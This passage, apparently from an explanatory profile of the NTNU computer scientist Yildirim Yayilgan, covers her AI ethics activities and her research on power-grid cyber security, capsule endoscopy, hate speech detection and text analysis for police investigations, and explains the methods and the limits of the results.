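Low acceptance is more informative. Abomhara and colleagues argue that if most travellers think compulsory biometrics are disproportionate to their benefits, the case for expensive systems is much weaker. The thesis also aims, according to its title, to improve acceptance, which a border authority could do by fixing a bad system or by advertising it better. *How to do it right* favours promoting acceptance through openness about decisions, a clear purpose and stronger protection of personal rights.

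### Her stated views and ethics posts

According to her NTNU staff page, Yildirim Yayilgan's overall goal is intelligent systems that support people's decisions and act "ethically, legally, in a privacy preserving and an optimal way". She also wants to reduce bias and make AI easier to interpret, so that users can understand and check its decisions as they happen.

These aims can conflict, as her border research shows. A system that is optimal for catching fraud may need more data than privacy allows, and a lawful system may still treat some travellers badly. The statement gives the system a supporting role and leaves decisions to people, but it does not rank the four requirements.

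In March 2019 she presented SMILE and its challenges to human rights and privacy at the Falstad Centre, a Norwegian human rights centre. Her later talks on ethics went beyond border control. In 2021 she gave a keynote on the technical and ethical challenges of robotics and connected AI devices at a conference on robot ethics. In October 2023 she gave another in Jamshoro, Pakistan, on "scoping an ethical framework" for information systems.

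A month later she took the subject to the general public with a meeting at the House of Literature in Trondheim. Yildirim Yayilgan says she initiated the meeting and organised it with NTNU's research ethics committee. Its title translates as "Artificial intelligence: who decides, and can it go wrong?" The questions are relevant to her border work, since a traveller given an unexplained risk rating is left unsure who made the decision.

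She served on NTNU's research integrity committee from 2018 to 2024 and on a joint committee of the university and the regional health authority from 2022 to 2024. Integrity committees handle suspected misconduct, such as invented data or plagiarism, so these posts concern how researchers behave more than what AI should do. From 2019 she also sat on the ethics board of the Lying Pen of Scribes, a project on forged manuscripts, and on the advisory board of a programme in applied research ethics at her faculty.

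NTNU's description of MR PET includes work on "mitigating the consequences of the proposed AI act". The phrase could refer to helping organisations comply or to softening the law's effects. It describes the group's work, not her personal opinion of the act.

According to the description of the research network NettKISS, large language models are becoming part of critical infrastructure, which brings great opportunities but also new and complex risks. NTNU lists the network among Yildirim Yayilgan's projects but, unlike for most of the others, gives no role for her. The warning fits her interests, but there is no sign that she wrote it.

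## Research on power grids, medical images, hate speech and criminal investigations

Most of Yildirim Yayilgan's other research since 2015 has been on power grids, medical images, hate speech and criminal investigations. Doctoral students did much of it, usually as first authors of papers she co-wrote. In her CV, she names herself as principal supervisor of four of the five students below.

| Doctoral student | Subject | Doctorate | Her role |
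|---|---|---|---|
| Zenun Kastrati | Ontologies and document classification | February 2018 | Principal supervisor |
| Ahmed Kedir Mohammed | Capsule endoscopy | December 2019 | Principal supervisor |
| Doney Abraham | Security of power grids | 2024 | Principal supervisor |
| Ehtesham Hashmi | Hate speech | No date in her CV | Principal supervisor |
| Mads Skipanes | Text analysis in criminal investigations | 2026 | Probably a supervisor |

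### Power grids

A substation changes the voltage of electricity on its way to customers and can disconnect part of the grid when something fails. In a digital substation, a computer network links the sensors and switches to a control centre, where staff can remotely read a transformer's temperature or cut off a damaged line. An intruder on the network might be able to do the same. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers took remote control of circuit breakers, and 225,000 customers lost power.

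Grid operators were used to random failures, such as storms bringing down lines, but an attacker can pick the most important line or strike several substations at once. According to *Security of supply in smart grids with interacting digital systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, operators' usual risk management took little account of an attacker's intent, and they analysed cyber risks separately from ordinary ones. The title matches that of InterSecure, a project in which Yildirim Yayilgan led a work package.

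In *An Approach for Analyzing Cyber Security Threats and Attacks* (2022), Yildirim Yayilgan, Holik and colleagues describe the steps the Gjøvik group followed in two Norwegian projects. The researchers identify threats to a substation, model them, assess the risks and simulate the consequences. They mainly aim to show grid companies and others what an attack could do.

Threat modelling starts with a diagram of the substation's parts and the data that passes between them. For each connection, the researchers consider what could go wrong, such as someone posing as a legitimate device, altering a message or blocking the traffic. They then rank the threats by likelihood and harm. A false temperature reading from one neighbourhood's transformer would usually rank below an attack that left the control centre unable to see the whole grid.

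Researchers cannot safely attack a working substation, so the group built virtual ones. Filip Holik, the first author of its papers on the subject, used emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines. A simulation imitates only the behaviour relevant to the question, so it is easier to build but predicts less reliably how real equipment would respond. *Emulation of Digital Substations Communication for Cyber Security Awareness* (Holik, Yildirim Yayilgan and Olsborg, 2024) applies emulation to raising awareness of cyber security. Guro Olsborg is another of Yildirim Yayilgan's doctoral students.

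In *Cyber Attack Simulation and Detection in Digital Substation*, Abraham, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues (2023) also compared several machine learning algorithms for detecting two simulated attacks. In a replay attack, the intruder resends genuine old messages, so the control centre may see earlier, normal readings during a fault. In false data injection, the intruder sends invented readings. Logistic regression detected replay attacks best, with an accuracy of 94 per cent.

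Logistic regression turns warning signs into a probability by multiplying each sign by a weight learned from earlier examples, adding up the results to get a score z, and applying the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If z starts at −3 and each warning sign, such as a reading that repeats exactly, adds 2, then one sign gives a probability of 27 per cent and two give 73 per cent. An alarm set to go off at 50 per cent would need two signs.

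The 94 per cent figure does not show how many attacks the model caught. If 6 per cent of the messages belonged to an attack, a detector that never flagged a message would be 94 per cent accurate too. Real intruders may also leave different traces from simulated ones.

Abraham's doctoral thesis, *Smart Grid Security* (2024), covers the detection and consequences of attacks, as well as weaknesses in the grid such as unencrypted data and poor checks on the identity of devices. Abraham found that two classification methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, could significantly improve early detection. The co-supervisors were Mohamed Abomhara and Alemayehu Gebremedhin, who works in NTNU's manufacturing and civil engineering department. Gebremedhin and Yildirim Yayilgan had published together on district heating since 2015.

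On her NTNU staff page, she writes that she led the work on threat modelling, risk assessment and simulated attacks in ECODIS, a project on digital substations in the power grid. But in her CV she lists herself as a researcher in one of the project's work packages.

### Medical images

Researchers who simulate an attack know exactly when it happened, so they can label the data themselves. A doctor has to label medical images, which is slow and expensive. Much of Mohammed's research was about how to work with few labels.

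Polyps are growths on the lining of the colon, and some turn into cancer. Doctors usually look for them by colonoscopy, using a camera on a flexible tube. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera instead. The capsules in Mohammed's research measured 11 by 31 millimetres and had a camera at each end. Capsule endoscopy is less invasive than colonoscopy, but it produces about 50,000 images, which take 45 to 90 minutes to review.

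Mohammed's doctoral thesis, *Computational Techniques for Pathology Detection and Quality Enhancement* (2019), dealt with finding disease and improving the images. The university's record lists Yildirim Yayilgan and Øistein Hovde, a gastroenterologist at Innlandet Hospital Trust in Gjøvik, as his advisers, but her CV lists Marius Pedersen, a computer scientist at NTNU, as the co-supervisor. Pedersen, Hovde and Ivar Farup, also a computer scientist at NTNU, co-wrote the main papers with Mohammed and Yildirim Yayilgan. Yildirim Yayilgan led a work package in IQMED, a project on medical image quality, and organised its workshop on capsule endoscopy in 2017.

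In *Y-Net*, Mohammed, Yildirim and colleagues (2018) built a neural network that marks the position of a polyp in each frame of an ordinary colonoscopy video. Few labelled polyp images were available, so they reused a network that others had trained on everyday photographs and that could already pick out edges and curves. They paired it with an untrained copy. The trained network learned at a hundredth of the copy's rate so that it would keep its earlier abilities. They also penalised missed polyps more heavily than false alarms.

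The team trained Y-Net on 20 short videos and tested it on 18 others. It found 84.4 per cent of the polyps, counted frame by frame (recall), compared with 71.4 per cent for the best earlier method, and 87.4 per cent of its detections were correct (precision).

The test was lenient, since any overlap between the marked area and the polyp counted as a success. The totals also differed slightly, with 4,244 polyp frames for Y-Net and 4,313 for the other methods. This hardly matters, because Y-Net's recall would still have been 83 per cent if it had missed all 69 extra frames.

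Capsule images are harder to interpret than colonoscopy images because the light is poor, the resolution is low and nobody steers the camera. Labelling every frame would also take too long, so in *PS-DeVCEM*, Mohammed, Farup and colleagues (2020) trained a model on labels for whole clips. A label might record that a clip showed a polyp, but not in which frames.

Their model gives each frame a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and classifies the clip from the weighted average of its frames. In an invented example, a clip has three frames that score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for signs of a polyp. Equal weights give an average of 0.4, which makes the clip look healthy, but weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 raise the average to 0.75, which indicates a polyp. Training adjusts the weights to classify as many clips correctly as possible, and a doctor can then check the frames with the highest weights first.

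The dataset had 455 clips from 40 patients, with about half of the clips for testing. Its 14 labels included healthy tissue and debris as well as diseases. Averaged over all the labels, 61.6 per cent of the model's reported findings were correct (precision), and it found 54.6 per cent of the real ones (recall). A rival method had a recall of 89.1 per cent, but its precision was only 27.4 per cent, which would have left doctors with many false alarms to check.

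These averages cover other labels as well as polyps, and some labels had very few examples. Only three test clips showed tumours. Clips from the same patient could appear in both training and testing. Mohammed and colleagues sampled from all 40 patients so that the model would learn to distinguish diseases rather than patients, but a test on new patients would have better shown how useful the model would be in a clinic.

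Others at NTNU later made artificial images to address the shortage of training images. According to Norwegian SciTech News's *Capsule camera*, specialists mostly could not tell the artificial images from real ones.

Yildirim Yayilgan began working on skin lesions with Jon Yngve Hardeberg in 2016. Their work addressed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can resemble a harmless mole. In older methods, programmers choose the features that a computer measures, such as a mole's texture, while a neural network learns its own features from examples. Several of their papers, written with Tomas Majtner and others, combined the two approaches. A 2021 paper added information about the patient. Its co-authors included Blend Arifaj, whose master's thesis she and Hardeberg had supervised with Lule Ahmedi.

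### From ontologies to hate speech

In computer science, an ontology is a structured description of concepts and the relations between them. An ontology for banking might record that a mortgage is a kind of loan and that a loan has an interest rate. A program can then file a letter about a mortgage under loans even if the letter doesn't contain the word "loan".

Such maps are slow to build by hand and soon become incomplete. With Yildirim Yayilgan and Ali Shariq Imran, Kastrati developed SEMCON, a measure for finding new terms to add to an ontology. Its full name, "semantic and contextual objective metric", indicates that it uses both a term's meaning and its context. If "remortgage" often occurs near "mortgage" and is close to it in meaning, it is a good candidate. By Yildirim Yayilgan's count, Kastrati's doctorate, which Rune Hjelsvold co-supervised, led to six journal papers and four book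 chapters.

Yildirim Yayilgan, Kastrati, Imran and Fisnik Dalipi also used SEMCON to analyse social media posts in investigations of suspects. Yildirim Yayilgan reports that their paper won a 2015 best paper award at a conference on human–computer interaction.

Her later research on text is mostly about hate speech, and Hashmi is usually the first author. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religious or ethnic one. Language can be crude and offensive without being hateful, as in "The bloody bus is late again, you idiots."

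A comment such as "Get these people out of our town" is harder to classify. It is probably hate speech under a news story about a new mosque, but merely hostile under one about football fans who smashed shop windows. A model that sees only the comment has to give the same answer both times, so one of the answers will be wrong. People who label comments for training may also disagree about them, and the model then learns from inconsistent examples.

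Norwegian has less labelled text than English. In 2024 Hashmi and Yildirim Yayilgan published a study of Norwegian hate speech that used transformers already trained on many languages. A second paper that year, with three more authors, used "lexical and semantic augmentations". Augmentation creates extra training examples by changing existing ones, for instance by replacing "town" with "city" and keeping the label. In 2025 Hashmi, Yildirim Yayilgan and Abomhara used meta-learning across languages, which trains a model on a range of tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Other papers cover French, Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet) and texts that mix languages.

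Several of these papers use explainable AI, meaning methods that show which parts of an input led a model to its output. One simple method is to remove a word and see how the model's score changes. Suppose a model gives the harmless sentence "Muslims celebrate Eid today" a hate score of 0.7, and the score falls to 0.1 without the word "Muslims". The model is treating the name of a group as a sign of hatred, which is a serious fault. Its developers can then add harmless sentences about Muslims to the training data.

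An explanation might highlight "these people" and "out" in the comment about the town, whichever of the two news stories it appeared under. That would correctly show what the model relied on, but a moderator would still have to read the story to judge the comment. Explanations can also mislead. If either of two insults is enough for a high score, removing only one leaves the score high, so both appear unimportant.

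Rajendra Akerkar co-wrote at least four of the papers from 2025 and 2026, including one on explainable detection of hate speech in Norwegian. Another examined what research is needed to counter hateful speech and speech that incites violence. Its topic is close to the aim of SOCYTI, a project in which Yildirim Yayilgan supervises a doctoral student. She does not name the student, but Hashmi is the only student on her list who fits. SOCYTI is probably short for the project NTNU lists as "Violence-inducing Behaviour Prevention in Social-Cyber Space of Local Communities".

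She also lists a best paper award from a 2025 conference at the University of Lahore for a paper on improving text classification by combining linguistic and semantic features. She does not name her co-authors, but she, Hashmi, Akerkar and three others published a journal article with a very similar title that year.

### Criminal investigations

Yildirim Yayilgan worked with ontologies again in 2016, when she and Edlira Kalemi published a paper on using them for digital evidence from social media. A year later, with Ogerta Elezaj and Elton Domnori, they presented SMONT, an ontology for solving crimes through social media. Elezaj was first author of the papers that followed, including one in 2019 on knowledge graphs and one in 2021 on finding communities in criminal networks. Yildirim Yayilgan co-supervised Elezaj for a time.

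An ontology for crime defines the kinds of things an investigator may need to record, such as people, accounts, photographs and places, and how they can be related. A knowledge graph contains the facts themselves. Suppose it records that Anna owns an account, that a photograph was posted from it, and that the photograph shows a stolen bicycle. A search for people connected to the bicycle will find Anna, even if no single document mentions them both. But somebody must first extract these facts from the evidence, and the graph can't include a relation that the ontology doesn't define.

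Investigators often have to work with interviews, reports and messages in ordinary language. Policing TV interviewed Mads Skipanes while he was a doctoral student, introducing him as a police chief inspector. The interview covered the gap between investigative methods and information technology. In 2025, Skipanes, Yildirim Yayilgan and Johannes Lorentzen published an article on the role of case management systems in investigations.

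The same year, Skipanes, Yildirim Yayilgan and three others presented a study of automatic summarising and retrieval-augmented generation as ways to help investigators handle large case files. The study included an evaluation on real cases. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. The investigator can read the passages to check the answer.

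A detective might ask, for example, who had the use of a blue van on 3 May. If the search returns ten passages, including six of the file's eight relevant ones, precision is 60 per cent and recall is 75 per cent. The detective would spend a few minutes reading the four irrelevant passages. Missing the other two relevant passages could do more harm, especially if one of them clears a suspect, because the answer may look complete without them.

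Summaries can similarly turn a doubtful statement into firm evidence. A witness may say, "I think it was Per, but it was dark," and the summary may read, "The witness identified Per." Testing on real files is valuable because invented documents may lack the hesitation, slang and contradictions of real witness statements. According to Policing TV, Skipanes stresses critical thinking and validation when police introduce AI.

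Real case files are also hard for other researchers to obtain. In an independent review, *Computational text analysis on unstructured police data*, Lukmanjaya, Halmich and colleagues (2026) concluded that such methods can extract key information. They recommended a structured way for police to share data with researchers and called for clearer reporting of ethics approvals and the methods' limitations.

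Skipanes's doctoral thesis, "Operational Crime Analysis", followed in 2026 and presents a computational framework for analysing text in criminal investigations. Yildirim Yayilgan was very probably one of his supervisors. In NTNU's publication list, her name comes directly after his, followed by three others, with no roles given. The entry for Abraham's thesis has the same form, and the names after Abraham's are those of the recorded advisers, starting with Yildirim Yayilgan, the principal supervisor. This suggests she may have been Skipanes's principal supervisor too, but she does not list him among her students in her CV.
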